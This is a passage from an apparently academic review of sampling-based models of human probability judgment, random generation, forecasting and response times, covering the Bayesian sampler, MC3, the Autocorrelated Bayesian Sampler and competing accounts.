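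The estimates of b are all below 1, so the prior is U-shaped, with most events either very likely or very unlikely. Zhu and his co-authors had found almost the same shape in language. They estimated b at 0.27 from how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" occur in a large collection of British texts and what probabilities people attach to them. A smaller b also means a weaker correction. With b = 0.29 instead of 1, the average judgments in the conjunction example are 0.14 for the single event and 0.15 for the conjunction, so the conjunction is wrongly rated as more likely, but only slightly.

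Most kinds of error, such as typing mistakes, add variance and so cannot produce a line that starts below zero. Rounding may be an exception, because someone who rounds answers of 4%, 5% and 6% to the nearest 5% shows no variance even though their average is above zero. The evidence also comes mainly from groups, since the effect was statistically significant for only 76 of the 323 participants individually. Sundh and his co-authors add that models in which noise acts on a log-odds scale can produce the same pattern, though only with particular parameter values.

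They also object to PT+N on conceptual grounds, because it is less clear why people would misread events they have only imagined than why they would misremember past ones. This matters because Costello and Watts extended their model from estimates of frequency to inferences in *Probability Theory Plus Noise*, and PT+N has to cover future events that nobody has experienced. However, the mean-variance test cannot rule out misreading, because misreading moves a point along the curve without changing the curve's shape, so people could both misread their samples and correct for having few of them.

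### A reanalysis that favours noise

*Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments* (Powell, 2023) reanalysed the data from the two 2020 experiments and reached a different conclusion. Powell left out the questions about "warm" and "snowy" and, in the first experiment, those with "or". He first fitted the models to each person's average answers. The best model treated conditional probabilities as the Bayesian sampler does, but allowed b to exceed 1. PT+N with the revised account of conditional probability makes the same average predictions, so this comparison settled how people judge conditional probabilities but not why their judgments are conservative.

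Powell then modelled every individual answer, allowing for rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% and for some stray answers unrelated to the model. The noise model fitted much better in both experiments. Fitting it meant treating 11% of answers as stray in the first experiment and 4% in the second, compared with 43% and 26% for the Bayesian sampler.

The main reason is that a prior excludes extreme answers. Apart from rounding, a person using the Bayesian sampler can never answer below d or above 1 − d. When Powell estimated d from the average answers, 41% of the answers in the first experiment and 60% in the second were outside these limits. The Bayesian sampler also predicts that people who take fewer samples will be more conservative. Sundh and colleagues found this relationship in both experiments (correlations of −0.44 and −0.54 between N and d). Powell found only a weak relationship in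 the first experiment, due to a handful of participants, and none in the expected direction in the second.

The two analyses disagree partly because they estimate very different values of d. Sundh and his co-authors put it at 0.05 in the second experiment, which would exclude only answers below 5% or above 95%. Powell's first analysis put it above one third for 37 of 83 participants. Sundh's analysis did not require a person's underlying probabilities to be coherent, and did not check how many answers fell outside the permitted range. Powell had to change both models to make them produce a continuous range of answers, and he acknowledges that other assumptions might have led to a different result. Some of his estimates are also hard to interpret under either theory. For a person with 20 samples and d = 0.30, the Bayesian sampler gives b = 15, a very strong belief that most probabilities are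 near one half, while its rival implies that the person misreads 30% of their own samples, which would be very careless.

If both estimates are roughly right, they measure different things. The variance of people's answers suggests that they make a small correction after sampling, but their average answers are much too conservative for that correction to explain. Misreading, or some other source of error, would then have to account for the rest of the conservatism. There is much stronger evidence that people judge conditional probabilities by imagining cases in which the condition holds.

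### Coherence and accuracy

The Bayesian sampler gives up some coherence to gain accuracy, which might suggest that accurate people are less coherent. Some psychologists have argued that coherence has little practical value. Earlier studies seemed to support them: more expert doctors made more accurate estimates but not more coherent ones, and economists' estimates about prostate cancer showed almost no correlation between accuracy and coherence.

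Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, tested the link with poker. In Texas hold'em, the dealer turns up three shared cards, called the flop. The participants were 45 novices, 37 occasional players and 186 experts from an online forum for professionals. They estimated, for example, how many flops in 1,000 would contain one, two or three suits. They also answered equivalent questions about coloured balls in an urn. The three answers in each set should add up to 1,000, so the researchers measured incoherence by how far the total was from 1,000. They measured inaccuracy by how far each answer was from the correct one.

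Accurate answers necessarily add up correctly, so measuring accuracy and coherence on the same answers would automatically produce a correlation. The researchers therefore compared coherence on one set of questions with accuracy on another, which gave 30 correlations for each group. Novices had 25 significantly positive correlations, occasional players had 16 and experts had 27. No group had a significantly negative one. The experts were better on both measures. Recent poker experience and knowledge of gambling fallacies explained almost none of the correlation within the groups.

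The Bayesian sampler can explain this if people differ in how many samples they take. For three exclusive events that cover every possibility, its average judgments add up to 1 + b/(N + 2b). With b = 1, the total is 1.20 for someone who takes three samples and 1.08 for someone who takes ten. The second person is also more accurate, because their estimates vary less and depend less on the prior. When N is fixed, a stronger prior can make judgments more accurate but less coherent, while a larger N improves both. The researchers' simulations suggest that the link between coherence and accuracy would have been too weak to detect in some of the earlier studies. But they inferred the differences in sample size from the judgments, and people who took more care over every question would also have been more coherent and more accurate.

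## Dependence between successive answers

Sundh and colleagues' estimates of sample size assume independent samples. But if people's answers come fairly directly from a local sampler, each answer should depend on earlier ones. Averaging over trials or people hides this dependence, so researchers ask one person the same question hundreds of times.

### Patterns in a long series

In 1995, Gilden, Thornton and Mallon had people repeatedly reproduce the same interval of time. Castillo and colleagues report, in their paper on the samplr package, that people's errors depended on their earlier errors, both recent and old. Gilden's team measured this with a power spectrum, which splits a series into waves of different frequencies and gives the strength, or power, of each. In a series of 1,000 answers, the slowest wave rises and falls once, and the fastest changes direction with every answer.

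On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the slope of the spectrum shows how far back the dependence reaches. Independent errors have about the same power at every frequency, so the slope is 0. In a random walk, where each answer is the last one plus a random step, a frequency ten times lower has a hundred times the power, so the slope is −2. People's slopes are usually near −1, so a frequency ten times lower has about ten times the power. This is called 1/f noise, a term researchers generally accept for slopes from −0.5 to −1.5. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* notes that it also appears in response times and when people repeatedly reproduce a length of one inch. Sanborn and colleagues add that it can account for more of the variance in response times than the experimental manipulation does.

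Zhu, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the structure of cognitive noise*, repeated the timing task and also analysed the changes between successive answers. Participants listened to a minute of beeps that were a third of a second, one second or three seconds apart. They then drummed the interval on the space bar, without feedback, until they had pressed it 1,030 times or run out of time, which could take an hour for the three-second interval. Thirty people, ten for each interval, produced enough answers to analyse. Their average intervals were a little long (3.50 seconds for the three-second target), and the slopes for the three groups were −1.10, −1.45 and −1.27. Twenty-one of the 30 participants had slopes in the range for 1/f noise, and the other nine had steeper slopes, closer to a random walk.

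The changes between successive answers had heavy tails: most were small, but very large ones were much more common than a bell curve predicts. One can measure this by ranking the changes by size and comparing each with the value expected at that rank under a bell curve. In Sanborn and colleagues' example, a change expected to be three standard deviations from the average was about five away. Zhu and colleagues found heavy tails in 23 of the 30 participants.

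Large changes also tended to follow large changes, and small ones to follow small ones, although it was hard to predict whether the next change would be up or down. Economists know this pattern from share prices and call it volatility clustering. Its measure is the autocorrelation of the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction. (Even with independent answers, two successive changes have an answer in common, so their sizes correlate slightly, but changes further apart do not.)

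### Why one chain is not enough

In the simple chain from the discussion of anchoring, the correlation between neighbouring answers was r = 0.8. Answers ten apart have a correlation of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and answers thirty apart have almost none. Such a chain has almost no slow drift. The table shows the power of slow waves relative to a wave that repeats every ten answers.

| Series | Repeats every 1,000 answers | Every 100 | Every 10 |
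|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One chain, r = 0.8 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Sum of three chains, r = 0.5, 0.95 and 0.995 | 99 | 11 | 1 |
| Exact 1/f noise | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Random walk | 9,700 | 97 | 1 |

A single chain's spectrum is almost flat at low frequencies. But the sum of a fast chain, a slower one and a very slow one, all independent and with equal variance, is hard to distinguish from 1/f noise over this range. A sampler could therefore produce 1/f noise if it combined movements at several speeds.

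Metropolis-coupled MCMC (MC3) does something like this. Statisticians devised it for distributions with several separate peaks, where a single local chain tends to get stuck on one. It runs several chains at once, each with its own temperature T, and each chain samples in proportion to p(x)^(1/T) instead of p(x). A higher temperature flattens the chain's target distribution, so hotter chains cross improbable regions more easily. (A language model's temperature flattens its next-token probabilities by the same formula.) Only the chain with T = 1, the cold chain, supplies answers, so in the long run they still follow the correct distribution.

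Suppose someone's beliefs about a three-second interval form a bell curve centred on 3.0 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.3. With one hot chain at T = 4, whose bell curve is twice as wide, MC3 works as follows:

1. Each chain takes an ordinary Metropolis-Hastings step to a nearby value or stays put, according to its own target. Say the cold chain is now at 3.0 and the hot chain at 3.6.
2. The sampler proposes that the two chains swap values.
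3. It computes the ratio [p(hot chain's value) / p(cold chain's value)]^(1 − 1/T). A value two standard deviations from the centre has 0.135 times the density of the centre, so the ratio is 0.135^0.75, or 0.22.
4. It accepts or rejects the swap by the usual Metropolis-Hastings rule, so here the swap happens 22% of the time.
5. The cold chain's value becomes the next answer, and the cycle begins again.

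After a swap, the answer jumps from 3.0 to 3.6 in one step. These jumps produce the heavy tails. If 95% of changes came from local steps with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds and 5% from swaps with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, about 1.9% of all changes would be more than three standard deviations from the average, compared with 0.3% under a bell curve.

The jumps come in clusters because the size of a jump is the distance between the chains, which changes slowly. While the chains are far apart, each swap is a large change. A swap to an improbable value is also easy to reverse. In the example, the ratio for swapping back is 1/0.22, or about 4.5, so the sampler would certainly accept that proposal if neither chain had moved in the meantime. In a single chain, the proposed step has the same typical size everywhere, so the size of one change is a poor predictor of the size of the next.

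The slow drifts come from the hot chains. If all the chains take steps of the same size, a chain at T = 4 has twice as far to travel and needs about four times as many steps, because the time a random walk takes grows with the square of the distance. Swaps then pass some of this slow movement to the cold chain. This explanation is a sketch, not a proof. Zhu and colleagues relied on simulations, and say there was no reason to expect in advance that any sampler would show both 1/f noise and heavy tails.

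Sanborn and colleagues compared MC3 with simple MCMC and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the distribution to choose its proposals. MC3 was the best match for 28 of the 30 drummers, and simple MCMC was the best match for none. The comparison used two numbers per person, the slope of the spectrum and a measure of the tails, so it did not test clustering. MC3 also produced heavy tails for all 30 simulated participants, including the seven whose real counterparts did not have them. For the individual series they show, Sanborn and colleagues think the sampler may need a heavy-tailed target to produce tails as heavy as the person's.

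In a second task, ten people typed animal names as they came to mind, for about an hour or until they had entered 1,024. The intervals between names had heavy tails for all ten people and 1/f noise for nine. Simple MCMC did slightly better than MC3 on this task and was the best model for seven people. Zhu and colleagues gave the samplers a target with several peaks because animals form clusters in memory. A simple algorithm can thus produce complicated behaviour when its target is complicated. In the first task, the target for a time interval had only one peak, so it is less clear why people would need several chains. Zhu and colleagues speculate that people use a general-purpose algorithm because they can never be sure that there isn't another peak.

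### Wandering attention and unsteady hands

Sources other than a sampler can also produce combined movements at several speeds. Someone who presses a space bar for an hour may grow bored over the session, lose concentration for a minute at a time and press unevenly from one beat to the next. Three such sources with suitable strengths would produce the same spectrum as the three chains in the table. Other researchers attribute 1/f noise to self-organised criticality, in which a complex system keeps shifting between stable states without any outside push.

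Random delays between the intended moment and the press are the least likely explanation. A long delay would make one interval longer and the next one shorter, so independent delays would add rapid alternation to the series and almost nothing to its slow fluctuations. Zhu and colleagues also note that 1/f noise disappears when people only have to press a button whenever a target appears at random, even though the finger movement is much the same.

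Lapses of attention are harder to rule out as an explanation. Zhu and colleagues excluded intervals more than three times as long as the target, and further analyses convinced them that lapses did not cause the heavy tails. Yet a brief lapse could stretch a three-second interval to six seconds, which their filter would not exclude, and a run of lapses would look like volatility clustering. They also object that purely statistical descriptions of the noise do not explain why people's averages follow the target. This is a good objection to a formula alone, but an ordinary sense of time would explain the averages even if drifting attention produced the noise. The timing data show that MC3 could produce these patterns, but ruling out drifting attention would require measuring attention separately during the task.

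### Asking people to be random

When people try to produce a random sequence, such as numbers drawn from a hat, they repeat items too rarely, move to neighbouring items too often and keep going in the same direction for too long. One explanation, Alan Baddeley's schema account, is that people follow learned routines, such as counting up in twos, and switch routines when the sequence starts to look predictable. The sampling explanation is that people report what their sampler produces, and that a local sampler's output is never fully random.

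*Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum* (Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2024) tested this with heights, which people have no routine for counting through. Twenty people called out random heights of British men or women, about one every two seconds for five minutes. In one session they were supposed to make every height equally likely, and in the other to make each height as common as it is in the population. The researchers compared each sequence with shuffled versions of itself.

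| | People's sequences | Shuffled sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last height | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Moves to a height one unit away | 22% | 7% |
| Reverses direction | 47% | 65% |
| Reverses direction from the middle of the range | 41% | 51% |

Independent values reverse direction about two-thirds of the time, because the second of any three different values is equally likely to be the lowest, the middle or the highest, and the direction reverses unless it is the middle one. Small steps make reversals rarer, so the overall figure of 47% fits any local sampler. The last row is more informative because, in the middle of the range, simple MCMC and MC3 are both about equally likely to go up or down, however small their steps. People reversed only 41% of the time there, so they had some tendency to continue in the same direction.

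Castillo and colleagues explained this with momentum. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the current value as a ball on a surface whose low points are the most probable values. It gives the ball a random push and proposes the place where the ball ends up. In the version with recycled momentum, part of the previous push carries over:

new push = a × old push + √(1 − a²) × random push

If a is 0, each push is independent of the last, and the ball reverses half the time. On a nearly flat surface, the probability that two successive pushes point in opposite directions is arccos(a)/π, so people need to carry over only a modest part of each push (a of about 0.28) for this probability to fall to 41%.

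The best of the eight models compared combined recycled momentum with the multiple chains of MC3. When people were asked to make all heights equally likely, local samplers as a group best described 14 of the 20, and a computer version of the schema account best described six. When people were asked to follow the distribution of heights in the population, the numbers were 15 and three. The schema model also cannot explain why the heights most people gave in this second condition were closer to a bell curve, because it is designed to produce all items equally often.

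The schema model had its advantage in a second experiment, in which participants learned seven syllables, such as "ca" and "ha", in a row of hexagons or in a grid, and then recited them at random. It was the best model for 19 of the 20 people who had learned the row. Castillo and colleagues reasonably object that nobody could have built up habits with a display they had just learned, but the samplers still failed to match the data. People repeated a syllable only 4% of the time, compared with the 15% that shuffling would give, whereas a Metropolis-type sampler repeats an item whenever it rejects a proposal. Castillo and colleagues suggest that people may not say an item aloud if it is the same as the last one, in which case the spoken sequence would leave out some of the samples. People who had learned the grid showed no preference for neighbours and no momentum, and that condition did not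 distinguish between the samplers.

*Random Generation is What Comes to Mind* (Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether people edit or monitor their sequences. The same people produced items at random and also just as they came to mind, and the sequences departed from randomness in virtually identical ways. Individuals differed a good deal, but those whose items depended heavily on earlier ones in one task tended to show the same dependence in the other. These results count against the idea that people monitor their output to make it look random, since they had no reason to do so when saying whatever came to mind. They also count against the account in *The role of the working memory storage component in a random-like series*, in which people try to reproduce a learned picture of what random processes look like. Still, some participants may have treated the two instructions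 as the same task.

Part of the apparent bias against repeats may come from how researchers measure randomness. In three tosses of a coin, two heads in a row and a head followed by a tail each occur 0.5 times on average. But two heads in a row occur at least once in only three of the eight possible sequences, because HHH contains two of the four occurrences, while a head followed by a tail occurs in four sequences. Someone who goes by what usually turns up in a short stretch would therefore produce fewer repeats. *A Re-Examination of "Bias" in Human Randomness Perception* reports that people's sequences of two items look very close to random on this kind of measure. The argument does not explain momentum in sequences of heights, which researchers compare with the same heights in shuffled order.

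Random generation also gives an estimate of how long an independent sample takes. Castillo, Leon Villagra and colleagues (2024) found in *People Need About Five Seconds to be Random* that people can produce a height or lifespan unrelated to the earlier ones every four to five seconds, whatever the pace or the instructions. Vul and colleagues assumed a few hundred milliseconds when they argued for taking one sample. The four to five seconds include choosing words and saying them, so a silent sample may be quicker. But if the estimate is roughly right, people who decide within a second or two must usually rely on samples that depend on one another.

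### Forecasts and imagined gambles

Forecasting tasks test whether these patterns persist when the right answer keeps changing. In a random walk, the best forecast of the next value is the current one, so ideal forecasts change as much as the walk does. Suppose a forecaster knows this but adds an independent error to each forecast. If the steps of the walk have variance s² and the errors have variance σ², the changes between forecasts have variance s² + 2σ², which is three times the variance of the steps when s² and σ² are equal. Errors at the response stage can therefore make forecasts too volatile. But if the steps and the errors are both normally distributed, the changes between forecasts are too, so such errors cannot produce heavy tails.

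In *How Do People Predict a Random Walk?* (2024), Spicer, Zhu and colleagues found that people's forecasts were too volatile and contained too many extreme changes. Models that draw samples fitted both the group and individuals better than models that update beliefs by Bayes' rule, learn from errors or extrapolate from past values. Sanborn and colleagues report that the sampling model MC3 fitted the overwhelming majority of participants in a price-prediction task better than models without sampling, and that response noise played only a minor role.

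Real share prices also show heavy tails and clustering. Researchers at the University of Warwick removed outside information and then all contact between participants, and still found both features in people's price predictions. They found them again when people reproduced time intervals. They conclude that variability within individuals is enough to produce these features. It may not be the cause in real markets, where news also arrives unevenly and traders react to one another.

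*Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* (Spicer, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to observe the samples behind a decision. In two experiments, each with about 50 people, participants saw pairs of gambles with stated probabilities. They spent two minutes typing outcomes as if they were playing the gambles repeatedly, and then chose a gamble. They typed rare outcomes too often. Based on the fitted lines, an outcome with a 1% chance made up about 7% of the typed outcomes in one experiment and 11% in the other.

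This resembles Lieder and colleagues' utility-weighted sampling, which favours extreme outcomes. But Spicer and colleagues found no detectable effect of the size of a prize or loss after accounting for its probability. The stakes may have been too low to test the theory properly. The largest prize was £256, participants received only 5% of the outcome of one gamble, and losses cost them nothing.

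The order of the outcomes only partly matched a local sampler. When a gamble had more than two outcomes, people tended to move to similar amounts, as a local sampler would. But they repeated themselves less often than independent draws would (57% of the time instead of 63% in the first experiment), whereas a sampler that rejects proposals should repeat more often. On average, the autocorrelation of the typed outcomes was no different from that of shuffled sequences. The two tendencies may have cancelled out, since moving to similar amounts makes the autocorrelation more positive and avoiding repeats makes it more negative. More than a quarter of individual sequences still showed significant autocorrelation, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance.

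Adding the typed outcomes to the stated probabilities raised the accuracy of predictions of people's choices from 67% to 72% in the first experiment and from 78% to 80% in the second. However, typing outcomes may have changed people's preferences. In the second experiment, participants chose both before and after typing outcomes, and they were more willing to take risks afterwards. In an earlier study with the same gambles, people who simply chose again showed no such shift.

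The first outcome people typed for each gamble closely followed the stated probabilities, and rare outcomes became too frequent only as they typed more. People normally take about ten seconds over such a choice, not two minutes. Relying on the first one or two outcomes they imagine would let them avoid most of this bias, but they would often fail to think of the rare outcome at all.

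## One sampler for estimates, choices, confidence and response times

Most of the models so far explain only one kind of answer. The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler (ABS), which Zhu and colleagues also used to explain anchoring and repulsion, derives six measures from one stream of samples: probability judgments, estimates, confidence intervals, choices, confidence in those choices, and response times. This makes it a good test of sampling theory as a whole, because an assumption that explains one measure must also fit the others.

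### One trial from start to finish

In the main example in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a participant briefly sees a cloud of 24 dots on a screen and has to say whether there were more or fewer than 25. The participant's posterior distribution covers every possible number of dots and is centred on 24. They cannot read probabilities from it and can only draw samples, using MC3.

The participant starts with a beta prior on the two responses, as in the Bayesian sampler. This prior is initially uniform, Beta(1, 1), but feedback from the previous trial adds one count to the answer that was correct, making it Beta(2, 1) or Beta(1, 2). Earlier trials have no effect. Each new sample adds one to the count for the answer it supports. Sampling ends when the difference between the two highest counts reaches a threshold Δ, which is called the max-minus-next rule.

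Suppose the last correct answer was "fewer" and Δ is 2. The counts below follow Zhu and colleagues' example, but the dot numbers are invented.

| Sample | Number of dots | Count for "fewer" | Count for "more" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 27 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 26 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 23 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 22 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The participant answers "fewer". Their confidence is that answer's share of the counts, which is 5/8, or 62.5%. In general,

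confidence = (S + i) / (N + i + j)

where S of the N samples support the chosen answer, and i and j are the prior counts for and against it.

The response time is the time taken to draw the five samples. The wait for each sample is random, but samples arrive at a constant average rate of λ per second, so N samples take N/λ seconds on average, with a standard deviation of √N/λ. Assuming five samples per second, this participant would take about 1 second on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 seconds.

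If the experimenter then asks how many dots there were, the participant reuses the same samples. The estimate is the last sample, 22, because earlier samples are more likely to reflect where the sampler started. For a 60% confidence interval, the participant sorts the five samples and reports the second and fourth, 23 and 26. When people are asked only for an estimate, an interval or a probability, rather than to choose between answers, Zhu and colleagues assume that they draw a fixed number of samples.

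In this example the estimate lies outside the participant's interval. With five independent samples this would happen 40% of the time, because the last sample is equally likely to have any of the five ranks. Zhu and colleagues recognise this consequence and suggest testing it. If people's estimates nearly always fall inside their intervals, people must be basing their estimates on something other than the last sample, such as the average.

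### Effects of the shared samples

Zhu and colleagues list 22 known effects that the full model should produce. Removing the prior, the autocorrelation or the stopping rule makes the model miss six or seven of them, so all three parts are needed. The matches are all qualitative, meaning that the simulated averages or curves move in the right direction, but nobody adjusted the model to reproduce people's actual numbers. Zhu and colleagues did not simulate two of the 22, the effects of naming typical and untypical examples. They expect the ABS to produce these because earlier models do.

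People produce confidence intervals that are far too narrow, yet they judge quite accurately how likely a given interval is to contain the answer. Small samples explain both findings. A participant who draws five independent samples gives the range from the second-lowest to the fourth-lowest as a 60% interval, because it includes three of the five. But five samples divide a distribution into six parts that are equally large on average, and this range covers only two of them, so it contains a third of the distribution on average. Someone who judges a given interval uses the proportion of samples that fall inside it, which is right on average. Juslin and co-workers had already proposed this explanation in 2007.

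The timing of errors is harder to explain. If each sample independently favours the correct answer with the same probability, and the prior is even, errors and correct answers take the same time on average. People's errors tend to be slower than their correct answers in difficult tasks that stress accuracy, and faster in easy tasks that stress speed.

In the ABS, slow errors come from autocorrelation. If the sampler starts deep in the region of the correct answer, the first few samples agree and the trial ends quickly. If it starts elsewhere, the samples are more mixed. As a rough approximation, suppose 90% of samples favour the correct answer on half the trials and 60% do on the other half, with Δ = 2. Errors then take 3.8 samples on average and correct answers take 3.0, because nearly all the errors come from the slower trials.

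Fast errors come from the prior. Suppose 90% of samples favour the correct answer on every trial, but on half of the trials the previous trial has given the wrong answer an extra count. On those trials, a single misleading sample is enough to cause an error. Errors now take 1.3 samples on average, and correct answers take 2.3.

The model also links confidence to response time. The table shows confidence after different numbers of samples, starting from the uniform prior.

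| Samples drawn | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence if Δ = 2 | 75% | 67% | 63% | 60% | 56% |
| Confidence if Δ = 6 | – | – | 88% | 80% | 69% |

Within one condition Δ stays the same, so slower decisions come from more evenly split samples, and confidence in them is lower. People show this pattern. They are also both slower and more confident when the experimenter stresses accuracy instead of speed. Zhu and colleagues explain this by a higher Δ, which raises confidence for any given number of samples.

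That explanation may not hold, because a higher Δ also makes people draw more samples, which lowers confidence. If the samples are independent, raising Δ from 2 to 6 raises average confidence from 73% to 83% when 90% of samples favour the correct answer, but lowers it from 70% to 66% when only 60% do. The simulations did show the right overall pattern, but they used strongly autocorrelated samples and some very easy decisions, both of which help produce that pattern.

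### Noisy evidence or sampled hypotheses

The drift-diffusion model is the standard account of quick choices. In *The Drift Diffusion Model*, Krajbich (2026) describes a person who gathers noisy evidence, keeps a running total of the difference between two options, and responds when the total reaches one of two boundaries. The drift rate is the average strength of the evidence. The other parameters are the distance between the boundaries, the starting point, the noise, and the time it takes to see the options and move a hand.

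The drift-diffusion model and the ABS both stop at a threshold, but they accumulate different things. In the usual drift-diffusion account of perception, people accumulate glimpses of the stimulus, and they need time because each glimpse is unreliable. In the ABS, people accumulate samples from what they already know, and they need time to explore that knowledge, though the dots may have vanished already. Each sample clearly supports one answer, but which sample comes to mind is random.

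The drift-diffusion model originally predicted that errors would be as fast as correct answers. Roger Ratcliff corrected this in 1978 by letting the drift rate vary from trial to trial, which produces slow errors just as the mixture of easy and hard trials does above. Letting the starting point vary produces fast errors. The ABS has a counterpart to each kind of variation, but derives them from the sampler and the previous trial instead of adding them separately. It also keeps the individual samples, so it can provide an estimate or an interval. The drift-diffusion model keeps only a running total, which isn't enough to provide either, although researchers have built related diffusion models for answers on a continuous scale.

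Krajbich reports that the drift-diffusion model fits choices and response times accurately in perception, memory and preference. Michael Shadlen's recordings of neurons in monkeys also support the model. The monkeys were judging which way a cloud of flickering dots was moving. Neural activity rose faster when more of the dots moved together, and reached the same level just before each decision. The dots stayed on the screen, so new evidence kept arriving, as the drift-diffusion account requires. The recordings are less informative about a choice between two gambles with printed odds, where there is nothing new to see.

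Choices and response times alone may not distinguish the theories. If samples are independent, counting them is a random walk with steps of one, and the drift-diffusion model is the continuous version of such a walk. Zhu and colleagues show that the ABS without autocorrelation or an adaptive prior is mathematically nearly the same as an existing random-walk model of visual attention. They also accept that people could first accumulate sensory evidence and then sample from the resulting posterior.

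Direct comparisons have so far given little reason for confidence in the ABS. Li, Castillo and colleagues (2023) noted in *Quantitatively fitting the Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler to accuracy and response time data* that nobody had quantitatively evaluated its account of accuracy and response times. They set out to fit both models to a moving-dots task and to find what the ABS would need to be competitive. Spicer, Li and colleagues (2024) built a version for choices between options people prefer in *Mental Sampling in Preferential Choice*. Its predictions corresponded strongly to people's choices but were less accurate than those of the leading models, although it also covered response times, confidence and valuations. The case for the ABS therefore rests on its breadth, but a broad theory with many adjustable parts can fit data too easily.

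### The modeller's freedom

A modeller who uses sampling can choose the distribution people sample from, the prior on responses, the algorithm and the number of samples. Different combinations of these can produce the same behaviour. If people choose an option 70% of the time, they may have a posterior probability of 0.70 for it and take one sample, or a posterior probability of 0.64 and follow the majority of three samples. A modeller can't distinguish these explanations from the choices alone.

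The best reply is to fix some of these quantities using other data. Lewandowsky and colleagues recovered people's priors from a long series of predictions, and Sundh and colleagues estimated the sample size and the prior on responses from the variance of repeated judgments. The ABS is also constrained because the same threshold determines how long people take and how confident they should be. Zhu and colleagues say they used a consistent set of parameters in all their simulations.

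That consistency has limits, because the sampler's typical step was 1% of the width of the target distribution in the simulated choice tasks and 67% in the estimation tasks. A person can make a choice and an estimate about the same dots seconds apart, and the theory doesn't explain why the step size should change so much. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the target distribution need not be Bayesian, since the sampler can use any beliefs that can be written as a probability distribution. This makes the ABS more widely applicable, but its successes are therefore not evidence that people's underlying beliefs follow Bayes' rule.

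If one stream of samples produces all these measures, they should also agree on how many samples people draw, and at present they do not. If each judgment uses a fixed number of samples, researchers can infer that number from the shape of the response-time distribution. Zhu and colleagues did this for probability judgments in three experiments, and their results, read literally, imply just over two samples per judgment, each taking between 3.4 and 4 seconds. Sundh and colleagues used the variance of judgments instead and estimated between 2.7 and 6.7 independent samples. But the samples in the ABS simulations are so autocorrelated that about six of them carry as much information as one independent sample, so people would need between 16 and 40 of them to match Sundh and colleagues' estimates. The gap may be smaller than this, because combining fast and slow participants makes the response-time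 figure too low, and people may take larger steps than the simulated sampler did.

Fitting the whole model to individuals would help settle this, but it is difficult because successive trials depend on one another and no formula gives the probability of a particular response. Zhu and colleagues suggest simulating many responses, comparing summaries of the simulated and real data, and adjusting the parameters until they match. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that this method would recover a unique set of parameters.

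Zhu and colleagues concede that MC3 matters only for the long-range dependence between trials, and that almost everything else follows from any sampler whose successive samples are positively correlated. Most of the 22 effects are therefore evidence for local sampling in general rather than for MC3 in particular.

They may not even require sampling. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2016) compares MCMC with hill climbing, a local search that looks only for a hypothesis with a high probability. Both move in small steps and depend on where they start. In the weather example from the first section, a simple hill climber that starts at fire moves to rain and stays there, because rain is more probable than either of its neighbours. A sampler keeps moving from rain to sun or fire and back. If a person stops after one or two steps, the two methods would look alike, so telling them apart requires giving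 people plenty of time and checking whether their answers still vary in proportion to the probabilities.

### Errors without sampling

Variational approximation, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, can also produce large errors. In the earlier example, ice and frost each have a probability of 0.2 and occur together with probability 0.16. An approximation that keeps the separate probabilities but treats the events as independent would give them a joint probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. More time would not remove this error, because the simpler distribution cannot represent the link between the two events.

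Zhu and colleagues accept that variational methods offer another explanation of human behaviour, but they do not test one. The main evidence for sampling instead is that people's choices vary. A purely variational reasoner gives the same answer whenever the evidence is the same, but Drugowitsch and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the departure from optimal choice was random. The remaining third was systematic, so it could come from a variational approximation. Both theories would be partly right if people form a simplified posterior and then draw samples from it.

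A person can learn from past cases to go straight from the evidence to an answer, without a new calculation each time. Researchers call this learned shortcut amortised inference. The medical test from the first section is positive for 80% of ill people and 9.6% of healthy ones. A doctor who has used it mainly on patients with an even chance of being ill will have learned that a positive result means about an 89% chance of illness. If the doctor applies the same rule to a population in which 1% are ill, they will still answer 89%, when the correct answer is 7.8%. This error is base-rate neglect, and it arises here without a small sample or a bad starting point.

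The two explanations predict different remedies. More thinking time should help someone who stopped sampling too early, while someone with a learned shortcut needs experience of different cases. The theories are easy to combine, since a shortcut could supply the point where sampling starts. The ABS already includes some reuse of this sort, because in the model people carry over samples from a choice to an estimate and adjust their prior after feedback. This reuse makes the model more realistic, but it also makes it harder to tell whether sampling itself explains the model's successes.

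Simple heuristics can explain individual errors with even fewer assumptions. Someone who always moves halfway from an anchor to their own best guess will show anchoring without using a posterior distribution, and someone who judges the probability of two events both occurring by averaging their separate probabilities will commit the conjunction fallacy. Defenders of sampling reply that each rule covers only a few effects. A fixed rule also does not explain why the variance of repeated probability judgments changes with their average as Sundh and colleagues found. These are fair objections to any single heuristic, but a collection of heuristics with added noise would be harder to rule out. The ABS itself uses a heuristic to decide when to stop sampling. Zhu and colleagues calculated that the best threshold shrinks as samples accumulate, but they used a constant one because it is simpler and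 performs almost as well.

### Results that would count against sampling

If people draw a fixed number of samples for each probability judgment, they should take equally long whatever answer they give. Zhu and colleagues found no relation between response time and answer in three experiments. But *The parieto-occipital cortex is a candidate neural substrate for the human ability* reports that 23 people who combined stated priors and likelihoods took longer as their answers approached 0.5, even after the analysis allowed for how far they had to move a slider. The max-minus-next rule would explain the delay, because evenly balanced samples take longer to produce a winner. However, sampling under that rule continues until one side is ahead, so nobody could answer exactly 50%, and people give that answer about 6% of the time. If the delay turns up in other tasks, the ABS will need a different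 stopping rule for probability judgments.

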